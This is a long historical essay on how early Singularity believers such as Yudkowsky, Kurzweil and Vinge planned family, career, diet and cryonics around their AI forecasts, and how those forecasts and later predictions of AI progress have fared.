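People who had committed themselves to one design found it hardest to change. Legg could keep his belief in general AI while moving to a new method and a much richer backer. A founder whose reputation rests on his own architecture has more to lose by admitting that another is better, and so does the inventor of the assembler. Yudkowsky is the exception, since he disowned his early design and lost little by doing so, but he had never built it and his readers had come for his writing.

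Restarting a career is risky even from a good position. Hanson called his return to university a roll of the dice and pointed out that a large fraction of the people who try it fail. His attempt was also possible partly because his wife moved with him and gave up the clients she had spent years finding.

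## Did people put off families, or plan around not dying?

Some people made concrete plans for not dying. They changed what they ate, signed cryonics contracts and took out life insurance to pay for them. Hardly anyone from the period said publicly that they had given up or delayed having children because of the Singularity. A few members of the Extropians list wrote about whether to wait, but more described the children they already had.

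### The janitor in Peoria

By late April 2002, the argument Fabulich had started about his savings had become one about how to live. On 26 April Fabulich, who had no family to support, asked Yudkowsky why working for the Singularity was so much better a bet than "raising a (mortal) family and retiring peacefully". He signed his messages with lines by the poet E. E. Cummings, to the effect that nothing makes sense unless you love someone.

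Yudkowsky answered on 3 May that the bet was good because of the "insane amount of leverage" that comes from living before the Singularity. He had explained this leverage in January. About six billion people were alive, and he doubted that there would be more than seven or eight billion even if the Singularity was delayed until 2025. That is fewer people than there are stars in the Milky Way. If civilisation spreads among those stars and lasts for billions of years, nearly everyone who ever lives will be born too late to affect how the Singularity went. He therefore thought that even a janitor in Peoria, Illinois, would probably have an accidental effect on the Singularity worth orders of magnitude more than the direct value of raising a mortal family.

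His practical advice was milder. He wrote that people should give the Singularity whatever share of their resources they devote to altruism. He left the size of that share open, so someone who wanted children for their own sake could agree with him and still have them.

Fabulich did not dispute the size of the stakes. He doubted that devoting his life to the cause would have any effect, even "to the millionth of a percentage point", and he was not sure that such an effect would be a good one. Both doubts fit into a simple formula. Suppose *N* lives are at stake, one person's work changes the chance of a good outcome by *d* in one direction or the other, and *p* is the probability that the change is for the better. The expected number of lives saved is

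*N* × *d* × (2*p* − 1)

Yudkowsky's figure of 60,000 lives for a change of 0.001 percentage points assumes that the change is certain to help. If it has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, the expected gain is 1,200 lives. Using Fabulich's millionth of a percentage point as well reduces the gain to 1.2 lives, about what a parent contributes by having one child. At exactly 50%, the expected gain is zero, however many lives are at stake. Counting all the people of the far future makes *N* enormous and the gain large again, but the result then depends on whether a person can tell a 51% chance of helping from a 49% one.

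Yudkowsky conceded that the direction of the effect was unknown, and replied that doing nothing also has unintended consequences. So does everything else a person might do, including raising a family. The janitor example weakens his argument, because someone who affects the Singularity by accident can't control the direction of the effect. A janitor with three children has accidental effects too, as do the children. Yudkowsky was comparing the indirect effects of one way of life with only the direct effects of another. His own work came to illustrate Fabulich's second doubt. Later that year he concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity if built.

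He also asked whether Fabulich would enjoy saying, after the Singularity, that he had seen it coming and had not even tried. The question is fair, but it applies only to futures in which the Singularity arrives and people survive it. If the Singularity never came, a person who had given up a family for it would have reason to regret that choice.

### Postponing marriage

A week or so earlier, Yudkowsky had said he sometimes argued to other people that not getting married for 10 to 20 years "really isn't all that much of a sacrifice" if those years are a tiny fraction of your life. He immediately added that this was not his own reason. He hoped he would live exactly the same way if an infallible prophet told him a truck would kill him half an hour before the rescue arrived.

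The sacrifice is small only if the long life happens. Fifteen years is 1.5% of a thousand-year life, but a quarter of the sixty or so years that a healthy 22-year-old can hope for. They are also the years when most people have children, so without new fertility treatments some of those who waited would have lost the chance. Both men were 22 at the time, and anyone who followed the advice at that age was 42 in 2022. A short timeline can also be a reason to marry at once. It was for the present-day blogger acotra, who compared it in *Til death or the Singularity* to marrying before going off to war.

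Yudkowsky wrote that he did not have a girlfriend, and described this as passing on one part of life. He thought that people who had relationships might be missing other things, such as working on AI, and that everyone's life would be incomplete in some way until the Singularity. He did not say that he would have married if he had expected a later date. Samantha Atkins (2002), another list member, doubted that he was sacrificing anything, since he was doing what he valued most, but she objected to such sacrifices as a general principle. She wrote that people alive now cannot be "totally mortgaged off" for the multitudes of the future, and that somebody unhappy in their work before the Singularity will probably be no happier after it.

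### "Who has time for kids?"

The closest thing to a first-person case is *Godhood vs Children* (fdoubt, 2001), in which an anonymous reader of the list wrote in June 2001 that he did not want children but his wife had decided she must try to have one. He hoped to help legalise drugs, end intellectual property, lengthen the human lifespan and eventually become posthuman. He asked "Who has time for kids?" and why some members he admired had them.

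He gave no date for the Singularity and did not say he would have wanted children without it. His goals may have caused his reluctance, or they may have given him a respectable way to explain it to people who shared those goals. There is no record of what the couple decided.

Yudkowsky told him not to worry about overpopulation or about wasting his limited lifespan, because "We can take care of that for you." The next month Yudkowsky called it a "cast-iron guarantee" that things would be settled by 2030, which helps explain his confidence. He thought the man should consider how he felt about babies and teenagers, whether his time was too valuable to spend on a child, and whether he wanted to bring a child into a "pre-Singularity world". Samantha Atkins replied to the promise, "Maybe, maybe not," and thought it more important to ask whether the man would be a good parent.

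Another member, Lee Corbin, objected that practically everyone is glad to have been born into a pre-Singularity world. Yudkowsky replied that the real choice was between being born before the Singularity and being born after it. Felix Ungman did not see the difference while the Singularity had yet to happen, and warned that a parent who held out for utopia would never have a child. The argument for waiting also faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A child conceived twenty years later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person, so waiting doesn't give the first child a better life.

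Yudkowsky confirmed that he had no children, but he saw some reason to have them. A child born before the Singularity might help bring it about, he wrote, although the child "would have to move tearingly fast" to grow up in time. A child born that summer would have been seven in 2008, his forecast date for the Singularity, but is now 25 and could be working at an AI company. The delay removed one of his objections to parenthood, at least for people who thought they could raise a useful child.

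Parents on the list doubted that there was a conflict. A member who signed himself T.0. Morrow compared having children to writing a doctoral dissertation, since both demand a lot at the start and bring rewards later. He wrote that he could have saved his time and money to buy more vitamins and hold out for a better life, but that joy now is worth more than joy deferred, and he was very pleased to be a father. Finney pointed out that many highly productive people have had children. He also suggested that the wife could do most of the work, which he admitted was out of fashion, but this would not have helped a woman with ambitions of her own. Bradbury thought that he and most people like him could shift the path to the Singularity by perhaps two years at most. If he was right, few people could use their influence on it to justify staying childless.

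Samantha Atkins thought Bradbury underestimated what individuals can do. But she also said she knew "what it is to refuse a lot" of life while waiting for the right time and the right work, and called it a wasting game. No one else in the discussion came closer to expressing regret. She did not say what she had refused, or whether a forecast had influenced her.

### Other evidence about children

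In September 2000 David Lubkin, a father on the list, remarked that he could think of only about five members, himself included, who had publicly mentioned having children. He also noted that many members were young and single, and people don't necessarily discuss their families on a list about future technology. Loree Thomas replied that she had three children.

Stirling Westrup answered that he and his wife would both love to have children, but it was starting to look as if they would need genetic modification and age reversal first. His wife had difficulty conceiving, did not want to pass on a genetic problem, and preferred to wait for proven ways to correct it. Westrup had tried to persuade her that correcting it would soon be easy. The forecast gave the couple some hope of having children after menopause, but they were childless for medical and ethical reasons.

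The science journalist Ronald Bailey joked about the same hope. In *Now That I'm Younger, I'm Thinking About Becoming a Father*, a fictional column for Reason set in the 2050s, he writes that he and his wife decided against children before they married in 2000. As a transhumanist, he writes, he would sometimes quip, "We'll have kids when we're younger", and his wife would roll her eyes. If the biographical details are true, the couple simply did not want children.

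Ten years after the Extropian threads, people who knew the forecasts well still gave ordinary reasons against having children. *Should you have children?*, a survey of LessWrong posts, summarises a November 2010 discussion in which the arguments against were the time children take, the loss of autonomy, emotional aversion and feeling unprepared. People may have had other reasons they didn't post, but childlessness alone is not evidence of a belief about AI.

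### Growing up with the forecast

In some families, children heard about the forecast from their parents. In *Immortality at last Ray Kurzweil's new book is a real stunner* (1998), list member Doug Bailey answered a joke that all Extropians seemed to be sterile by describing life with his three children. He and his wife constantly discussed transhumanist subjects at home. When his five-year-old son had to present his future plans at school, they included being immortal and being uploaded into the family computer so that he could think faster about what other plans he might have.

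Finney advised the anonymous husband to tell any children bedtime stories about posthumanity, and to teach them that one day, perhaps soon, science would mean nobody had to die. Lubkin wrote such stories for children aged four to eight, but had not found a publisher. Brent Allsop thought this was the most important work Extropians could do, partly because those who went into cryonic storage would depend on their children to revive them.

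One child of that culture, who later helped to build the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, remembers asking at age five whether death was certain. The mother answered that people would fix ageing before the child grew old, and that if this was wrong, the family would bring the child back. The parents were arranging cryonics for the whole household, and had books by Drexler and by Robert Ettinger, who popularised cryonics in the 1960s. This is an adult's memory from early childhood, but the parents had clearly thought about the possibility that their forecast would fail.

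The writer grew up feeling more or less immortal, and as an adult signed other people up for cryonics and saw their relief. In October 2014, the writer began expecting to die for the first time. The writer doesn't blame the parents, still has hope, and thinks people who grew up expecting to die give up too easily. The writer is now pained that talk of AI has become so full of doom that the future they used to imagine is hard to see.

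### Kurzweil's three bridges

Kurzweil had a personal reason to plan for survival, as his father had died of a heart attack in 1970, at 57, when Kurzweil was 22. At a conference in November 2002 he presented a programme he had devised with Terry Grossman, a longevity doctor. *Cryonics* (2002), the magazine of Alcor, the largest American cryonics organisation, printed his account. He called the programme "a bridge to a bridge to a bridge". Diet and supplements would keep people healthy until biotechnology matured, within 20 years. Biotechnology would then keep them alive until nanotechnology and AI transformed medicine about ten years later.

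The diet was moderately low in carbohydrates and fat, with far less sugar and refined starch and more of the fats found in fish, nuts and flaxseed. Followers also took large amounts of supplements to adjust their cholesterol, inflammation and blood sugar. Kurzweil argued that heart disease, cancer and diabetes take decades to develop, so people could find out how far these diseases had progressed and reverse them.

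The plan relies on medicine improving while a person waits. Suppose someone has *L* years left at today's standard of medicine, and each calendar year of progress adds *g* years to that. The person then lives for another

*L*/(1 − *g*)

years. With 25 years left and *g* at 0.2, this comes to about 31 years. At 0.5 it is 50 years, and as *g* approaches 1 it grows without limit, which is what Kurzweil and others call "longevity escape velocity". Five extra years from better habits are therefore worth a little more than five if medicine improves slowly, and could be worth centuries if it improves quickly. They are also worth having if there is no Singularity at all. Sensible eating is a good hedge for this reason, although heavy use of supplements costs money and has much less evidence behind it.

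The predictions have missed their dates so far. No treatment had stopped human ageing by 2022. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about Kurzweil and the Singularity, he also claimed in 2009 that technology could return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. In 2024 he predicted that diligent people would reach escape velocity by 2029. Kurzweil is 78 and still working, so the first bridge has worked for him so far, but more than half of American men who reach 54, his age at the conference, live that long anyway. If he dies too early, he wants to be frozen and expects future machines to reconstruct him.

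### Cryonics as insurance against a late date

Most Alcor members paid for cryopreservation through life insurance. In 2002 an applicant signed the membership documents in front of two witnesses and bought a policy large enough to cover the procedure, usually with Alcor as its owner and beneficiary. Alcor then issued identification tags with an emergency number. The premiums were low enough for a young person on a normal salary because few young people die.

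Cryonics costs vary widely. The president of the Cryonics Institute, a cheaper organisation in Michigan, told Business Insider that he had signed up himself, his wife and their three children. At $28,000 each, the total is $140,000. His mother declined and made him promise to bury her next to his father. In *On the unpopularity of cryonics*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant guessed that the full cost of joining Alcor at 35 and having the whole body preserved is $500,000 to $750,000. That includes dues, end-of-life expenses and the returns the money could have earned elsewhere. A person could accumulate that much over 45 years by investing about $1,750 to $2,600 a year at a steady 7%. The participant also warned of ridicule, quarrels between spouses and disruption to the way families grieve.

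Cryonics offers a small chance of revival to someone who dies too soon. Its value is the probability of dying before the cure arrives, multiplied by the probability that everything afterwards goes well, including the preservation, the survival of the organisation and the revival. If the second probability were 5%, to take an invented figure, a 30-year-old who expects a cure in ten years would have about a 2% chance of dying first, so cryonics would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a long life. If the cure were fifty years away, the chance of dying first would be about half, and cryonics would add 2.5 points. Cryonics is therefore worth most to people whose forecasts are too early, provided they sign up anyway. A policy that expires after thirty years defeats part of the purpose, because it leaves the member uncovered in old age, when a late Singularity would matter most.

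Yudkowsky once treated such insurance as a duty. In *Normal Cryonics*, a post of January 2010, he described an event where ordinary parents had signed up their children, and called parents "lousy" if they could afford to do the same and did not. Randall observes in *Martin Randall's Shortform* that Yudkowsky became quieter about cryonics as he grew more pessimistic about AI. The change is consistent with his pessimism, because a frozen person needs civilisation to survive as much as a living one does. If AI is likely to kill everyone soon, both probabilities in the calculation fall.

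### Those who died first

Several early transhumanists have died, and some were cryopreserved. The Believer describes Fereidoun Esfandiary's early career as a United Nations official and novelist. He changed his name to FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in that year, but he died of pancreatic cancer in 2000, at 69, and Alcor preserved his body. Finney developed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He died in 2014, at 58, and is also at Alcor. Bradbury, who in 2002 had expected average lifespans to reach about 90 within the decade, died in 2011, at 54. Vinge died in 2024, at 79, six years before the end of his predicted range for the Singularity.

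R. Michael Perry, who wrote for the same 2002 issue of the magazine as Kurzweil, devoted decades to Alcor and the cryonics movement, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *In Memory of Mike Perry* (2026). Few others made cryonics their life's work. Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024) counts a little over 200 people in storage at Alcor and another 200 at the Cryonics Institute, none of whom has been revived.

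## Were the forecasts wrong, or only early?

The forecasts that put the Singularity in 2005, 2010 or 2020 were wrong. Vinge's range runs to 2030 and Kurzweil's dates are 2029 and 2045, so it is too early to judge those. AI has advanced so fast since 2025 that the later dates look more reasonable than they did ten years ago. That is little help to anyone who planned for a Singularity in 2008, because they had to live through the years in between.

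### What counts as a miss

Yudkowsky's forecasts included single years, ranges of years, explanations of how a change would happen, and general trends, such as machines taking over more and more of what people do. Some have held up better than others.

His dates have all failed. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of mistaken AI predictions, has an entry for his 2001 guess that a seed AI would take off "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The archive gives 2010 as the predicted year. A defender could object that the range had another ten years to run, but 2020 has passed too. (The archive's name comes from the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which a wolf does come in the end.)

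Yudkowsky's prediction of how AI would be built is harder to judge, because he and Hanson each seem to have been right about part of it. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examines the prediction in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has some deep new insights, works on them for a while, and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson thought this underrated computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from large companies that used enormous amounts of both, which supports Hanson's view. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. The writer Gwern, who had followed Yudkowsky since the days of the SL4 list,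 replied to Garfinkel that modern AI looks more like Yudkowsky's picture, because a few dozen lines of general-purpose code, run on far more computing power, had replaced many of the specialised programs that Hanson expected.

Predictions about the direction of change have done best, but they are also the easiest to get right. Vinge wrote in 1993 that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century. Nothing that happened before the 2090s could prove him wrong. His prediction also didn't help anyone deciding in 2001 whether to save for retirement, because they needed to know roughly when these developments would happen.

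### The dates that are still open

Vinge (2010) revisited his forecast in *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk at an AI conference that July. He reported that friends now asked him whether the world was on schedule. He kept the dates of 2005 to 2030 and still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future. The forecast was conditional on avoiding catastrophe, so a nuclear war that stopped all research in 2020 would not have proved him wrong.

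His evidence was mostly that hardware was keeping up with Moravec's projections and that people were working on many separate routes. He had added one called "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, and no longer listed biology separately. He had less to report on AI software. Computer models and Bayesian statistics had taken over much of science, and he expected the next few years of driverless cars and machine translation to be very interesting.

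Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is still open, but the wait so far counts against it. If someone in 1993 took his word "surprised" to mean a 5% chance of a Singularity before 2005 and a 5% chance after 2030, and spread the other 90% evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, each year would get about 3.5%. Four of those years remain after 2026, so this person would have put the chance of reaching 2027 without a Singularity at only 19% (4 × 3.5% + 5%). With no other evidence, they would now think it nearly three-quarters likely to come by the end of 2030. Vinge expected many false starts in software, so he may have put more weight on the later years, which would make the wait less surprising.

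The abstract of Vinge's essay, also published as *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), predicts that people will have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, or by 2023. Nobody had created such an intelligence by then, but only a later success could show whether people already had the means. If a superhuman AI appears in 2029 and runs on the kind of computer that existed in 2023, readers could fairly say he was right.

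Whether Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 comes true also depends on its wording. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". His bet with Kapor only requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation, so he could win it even if that forecast is wrong.

The score for Kurzweil's past predictions depends on who marks them. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 that he had published in the late 1990s. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and so gave himself 86%. He marked leniently. For example, he counted his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery as true partly because people wore iPods pinned to their blouses. He also counted some predictions as essentially correct when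 the technology was still a few years away, because his book had made its predictions by decade. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had volunteers mark his predictions. They found the predictions surprisingly good but his own marking very inaccurate, and thought this cast some doubt on his later forecasts.

### Always about twenty years away

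Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, then at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), had already asked how well people predict AI in general. Their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, also of the Singularity Institute, had compiled by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

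Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the stated year if someone gave it a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the writer meant a range or a deadline. The database separated 62 predictions by people with relevant expertise from 33 by journalists, other writers and amateurs.

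Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. Predictions most often put the date 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 had much the same spread of years between the prediction and the predicted date. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more about the date than anyone else.

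By Armstrong's method, Vinge's 1993 forecast counts as a prediction for 2017, 24 years ahead. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 was also 24 years ahead. Kurzweil had calculated the computing power of each region of the brain and Vinge had not, but both chose dates about as far ahead as most people do. The midpoint of Yudkowsky's range, 2005 to 2020, was only 11 years after he published it, so he took a bigger risk of being proved wrong.

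One cynical explanation is that a date twenty years ahead makes a researcher's work seem important but comes too late to embarrass them during their career. A more innocent one is that AI depends on one breakthrough, a case Hanson thought unlikely. The expected wait would then stay the same until the breakthrough came, just as an old radioactive atom is no closer to decaying than a new one, and an honest forecaster would repeat the same number of years every time. But Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil argued from steady improvements in hardware, and on that reasoning the wait should get shorter.

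Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because experts judge well when they repeat a task and soon find out whether they were right, and nobody had ever watched a human-level AI being built. They also distinguished progress that comes from steady work and money, which they called "grind", from progress that requires new insight. People predict grind fairly well. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians, for example, seldom try to say when someone will solve a major open problem. Many forecasters reasoned that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's power. This assumes that AI requires only grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no argument for that assumption.

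The small study relied on one man's reading of 95 statements and described the clustering of expert dates as only weak evidence of a preference. Even so, it justifies doubting any exact date from the period, including those that may still come true.

### Did people expect it just before they died?

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, suggested that people predicted dates they could hope to live to see. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog The Technium, describes how Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab noticed that some of her colleagues seriously hoped to copy their minds into computers and live forever. For a talk in 1993, she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted this, and compared each person's date with the year they would turn 70. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said the two matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data.

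The journalist Joel Garreau suspected the same of other hoped-for technologies, so Kelly named his idea after Maes and Garreau. The Maes-Garreau Point is the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly proposed a law that most of the favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point. Besides the obvious reason, he gave an innocent one, which is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they set their predictions in a period they can picture.

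Kelly's own figures did not support his law very well. He collected all the Singularity predictions he could find, and only half of them gave a date the predictor would live to see, even if everyone lived to 100.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of their predictions. If people expect AI at the end of their lives, the predicted date should be close to the expected date of death. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 12 cases (22%). This is strong evidence against the pattern that Maes thought she had found. It does not refute Kelly's looser version, which fits any date within the predictor's lifetime. A 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years fits that version even if they never considered when they would die.

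Kurzweil is the best example of Kelly's claim that forecasters tend to place the Singularity within their own lifetimes. He would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and has a detailed plan for living that long. Yudkowsky was 21 when he guessed 2008 or 2010, so fear of missing the event is unlikely to explain his date. A forecaster with an obvious motive may still be right, but the motive is a reason to check the argument more carefully. Kurzweil published his in enough detail for anyone to do that.

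### Should old misses count against new warnings?

Garfinkel published his essay in June 2022, a few months after Yudkowsky wrote that misaligned AI would almost certainly kill humanity, which could only try to die with dignity. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent. He still thought Yudkowsky's arguments were worth reading, but wanted people to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who had studied the subject for a long time.

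Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had twice organised his work around a dramatic belief about technology that turned out to be false, first when he feared nanotechnology and then when he planned to build a superhuman AI by about 2010. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology mistake was especially relevant because Yudkowsky's later warning about AI was so similar. He also could not find anywhere that Yudkowsky had drawn lessons about forecasting from these mistakes. Yudkowsky had written at length about his early errors, but mainly to explain why he took so long to see that AI was dangerous.

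A made-up example shows roughly how much a false alarm should lower a reader's trust in a forecaster. Suppose the reader thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be careful or an alarmist, and that half of a careful forecaster's warnings come to nothing, compared with 95% of an alarmist's. After one false alarm, the chance that the forecaster is careful falls from 50% to about 34%, and after two, to about 22%. That is a large drop, but the calculation assumes that the two false alarms are independent and that the forecaster has not changed since. Most of Garfinkel's critics attacked one of these assumptions.

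Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time. He compared the nanotechnology forecast to an old school essay and listed his own teenage opinions, including that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone, start an organisation to prevent it and spend years working on it. He thought this revealed more about a person than a bad essay does. He seems right, though a person can change a great deal between 20 and 42.

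Habryka also complained that Garfinkel had picked the worst examples, and was confident he could write a more damaging article about any other leading figure in effective altruism. Garfinkel had already described his examples as cherry-picked. He later explained that he had used the first ones that came to mind, and admitted that he should have told readers this and that he had done little to weigh Yudkowsky's bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's many years of work on the subject. Garfinkel's evidence therefore showed that Yudkowsky had been overconfident, but not how much anyone should trust him.

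Habryka also argued that Yudkowsky had repeatedly and openly disowned his early views. One commenter thought this a poor excuse, because anyone can disown a prediction after it fails, and thought it a better excuse that the views were twenty years old. Another thought a forecaster who visibly learns from a mistake deserves more trust than one who would make it again. Garfinkel agreed that the question was whether Yudkowsky had learned from his mistakes, but was not sure he had learned the relevant lesson. Yudkowsky had become far more pessimistic about AI since 2001, but not obviously less confident.

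Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, and suggested following the general direction of his views instead of his exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that "one way to be early is to simply be excessively confident", so the first person to take an idea seriously is not always the best judge of it.

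Together, they make a good case for discounting Yudkowsky's dates and percentages while still reading his arguments. His failed predictions are much weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because many people who made no predictions for 2010 are also worried about it.

### Recent forecasters expected too little

Many AI forecasts now come due within a year or two, so forecasters get the quick feedback that Vinge and Kurzweil lacked. Lately their forecasts have more often been too cautious than too bold. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the main group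 to overestimate it, and only slightly. Assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have worked well.

Todd also underestimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, although critics had accused him in 2025 of believing company hype. He had expected the main drivers of progress, such as more training and more computing time for each answer, to keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

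Some forecasters came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked people to predict AI test scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for a test of simple computer tasks was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. For a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue but overestimated how much the public would care about AI. People who follow the field closely enough to fill in such a survey were therefore about right on several measures, and their misses on test scores and revenue were mostly underestimates.

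AI is now good at forecasting. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote that AI systems equal or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), published on 1 December, was slightly less favourable to AI. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference well within the range of chance. Professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), written in August, he judged that they were close and added that they could also solve important open problems in mathematics. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters,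 but Wilson's figures support his view.

Some predictions about what AI would not do have failed too. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) listed ten things that AI would probably be unable to do by the end of the year. One was to play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. In May, a Claude model finished one of the Pokémon games after several months of play. In June, a newer Claude model finished another Pokémon game in about fifty hours.

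The Singularity has not arrived in Vinge's 2010 sense of creatures who surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Four of the ten professionals in Wilson's tournament still beat every individual AI system. But AI has progressed much faster than most people expected even two years ago, so 2029 or 2030 is a defensible date for the Singularity.

### Was 2008 a reasonable date to plan around?

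Whether a decision was good depends on what the person could have known when they made it, while the result also depends on luck. Fast progress in 2026 therefore doesn't make it wise to have relied on a forecast of 2008. Forecasts should be judged the same way. Armstrong and colleagues examined the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the founders of AI research expected rapid progress. They concluded that the plan would have seemed the most reliable forecast at the time, because it came from the leading experts, and that it was badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom many AI researchers dismissed as an outsider, was far more accurate.

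Ngo pointed out in his exchange with Garfinkel's defenders that history happens only once, so we can't tell from a single good result whether someone judged well or was lucky. Looking at their reasoning also helps.

Suppose that in 2001 someone turned down a two-year professional course because they expected the Singularity in 2008. The course would have cost $60,000 in fees and lost wages, and then raised their pay by $10,000 a year. If the Singularity comes in 2029 and makes everyone rich, this person will be just as rich as if they had taken the course, but they will have missed out on $260,000 in extra pay between 2003 and 2029.

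Not counting interest, taking the course would have lost them $10,000 if the Singularity came in 2008 and gained them $200,000 if it came in 2029. If those were the only two possibilities, they would have had to be more than 95% sure of 2008 to justify refusing. They had no good reason to be that sure in 2001. Vinge's range ran to 2030, Leitl thought a date after 2020 most likely, and Yudkowsky, who had suggested 2008, called it a guess.

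## How did believers react as the dates passed?

Most believers reacted gradually. The early forecasts were ranges or guesses, so there was no single day when the Extropians knew the Singularity had failed to come. Over ten or fifteen years, some people gave later dates, some stopped giving dates, some changed their goals, and some lost interest. Nobody can say how common each reaction was, because the people who lost interest also stopped writing about it.

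Ben Goertzel postponed the date, putting it ten years away in 2006 and ten years away again in 2014. Yudkowsky became more guarded about dates. In December 1996 he told the Extropians list that he hated any idea about events later than 2010, because by then there would be minds that could solve in seconds whatever the list was debating. Two decades later, when he made a bet about the year 2030, he warned people not to read it as a firm opinion. In between, he had changed his goal from building a superhuman AI quickly to making sure nobody built a dangerous one.

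### Kaj Sotala stops calling himself a transhumanist

Kaj Sotala, the Finnish researcher who studied AI predictions with Armstrong, described in 2009 how people typically passed through online transhumanism. They spent several excited years joining mailing lists, reading for hundreds of hours and trying to convert everyone they knew. Then they noticed that discussion alone would not produce any of the technologies, and that the same people kept repeating the same arguments about whether a copied mind is really you. The label "transhumanist" also began to seem unnecessary, since nobody who uses a mobile phone calls themselves a "cellphonist". Some gave up the label. Others trained in a technical field and were soon too busy to read the lists, or saw how much work it would take and stopped trying.

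The people Sotala described had become bored or impatient long before anyone could prove them wrong. Most of the published dates were still in the future in 2009, and this account includes no failed predictions.

Sotala himself chose to work on AI strategy and spent several years researching it. He didn't enjoy the work or feel good at it, and thinking all day about how AI might destroy everything he cared about depressed him. He felt better as soon as he decided to stop. When somebody later asked why he no longer identified strongly as a transhumanist, he gave several reasons. Little seemed to be happening in life extension or nanotechnology, and he couldn't contribute much to either. He had also become less afraid of death after deciding that a person probably has no lasting self for death to end. He had been relying on the thought that AI would solve all problems, including his own anxiety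 and depression, but found that therapy and attention to his present circumstances worked better.

Only the slow progress is related to the forecasts. Sotala still considers AI clearly the most important development of the near future, but he now thinks it more likely to turn out badly than well.

One reader, who had seen many people fail at AI safety work, give up, and then adopt whatever beliefs made them feel better, suspected Sotala of rationalising. Sotala answered that keeping the label while doing nothing for the cause would be more of a rationalisation. He is glad that museums exist, but he doesn't identify with them. His answer is convincing about the label, and he still believed that AI matters. Another reader had lost faith in the same technologies but still called himself a transhumanist, because to him the word meant thinking about what humanity might become. He thought a person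 could have done that in the 1800s, and under a definition that broad, no failed prediction could count against the belief.

### Vinge imagines being wrong

In February 2007, with 23 years left in the range he had predicted, Vinge gave a talk in San Francisco about how the Singularity might fail to happen. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes a scenario in which programmers never learn to make good use of faster computers. Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures. Customers stop paying for hardware that nobody can exploit, so manufacturers slow down, and computers stop improving even though the laws of physics would allow further progress. General-purpose nanotechnology also fails, because it needed something like AI to succeed. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured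 puzzled nerds in old people's homes in 2040, asking where the Singularity was.

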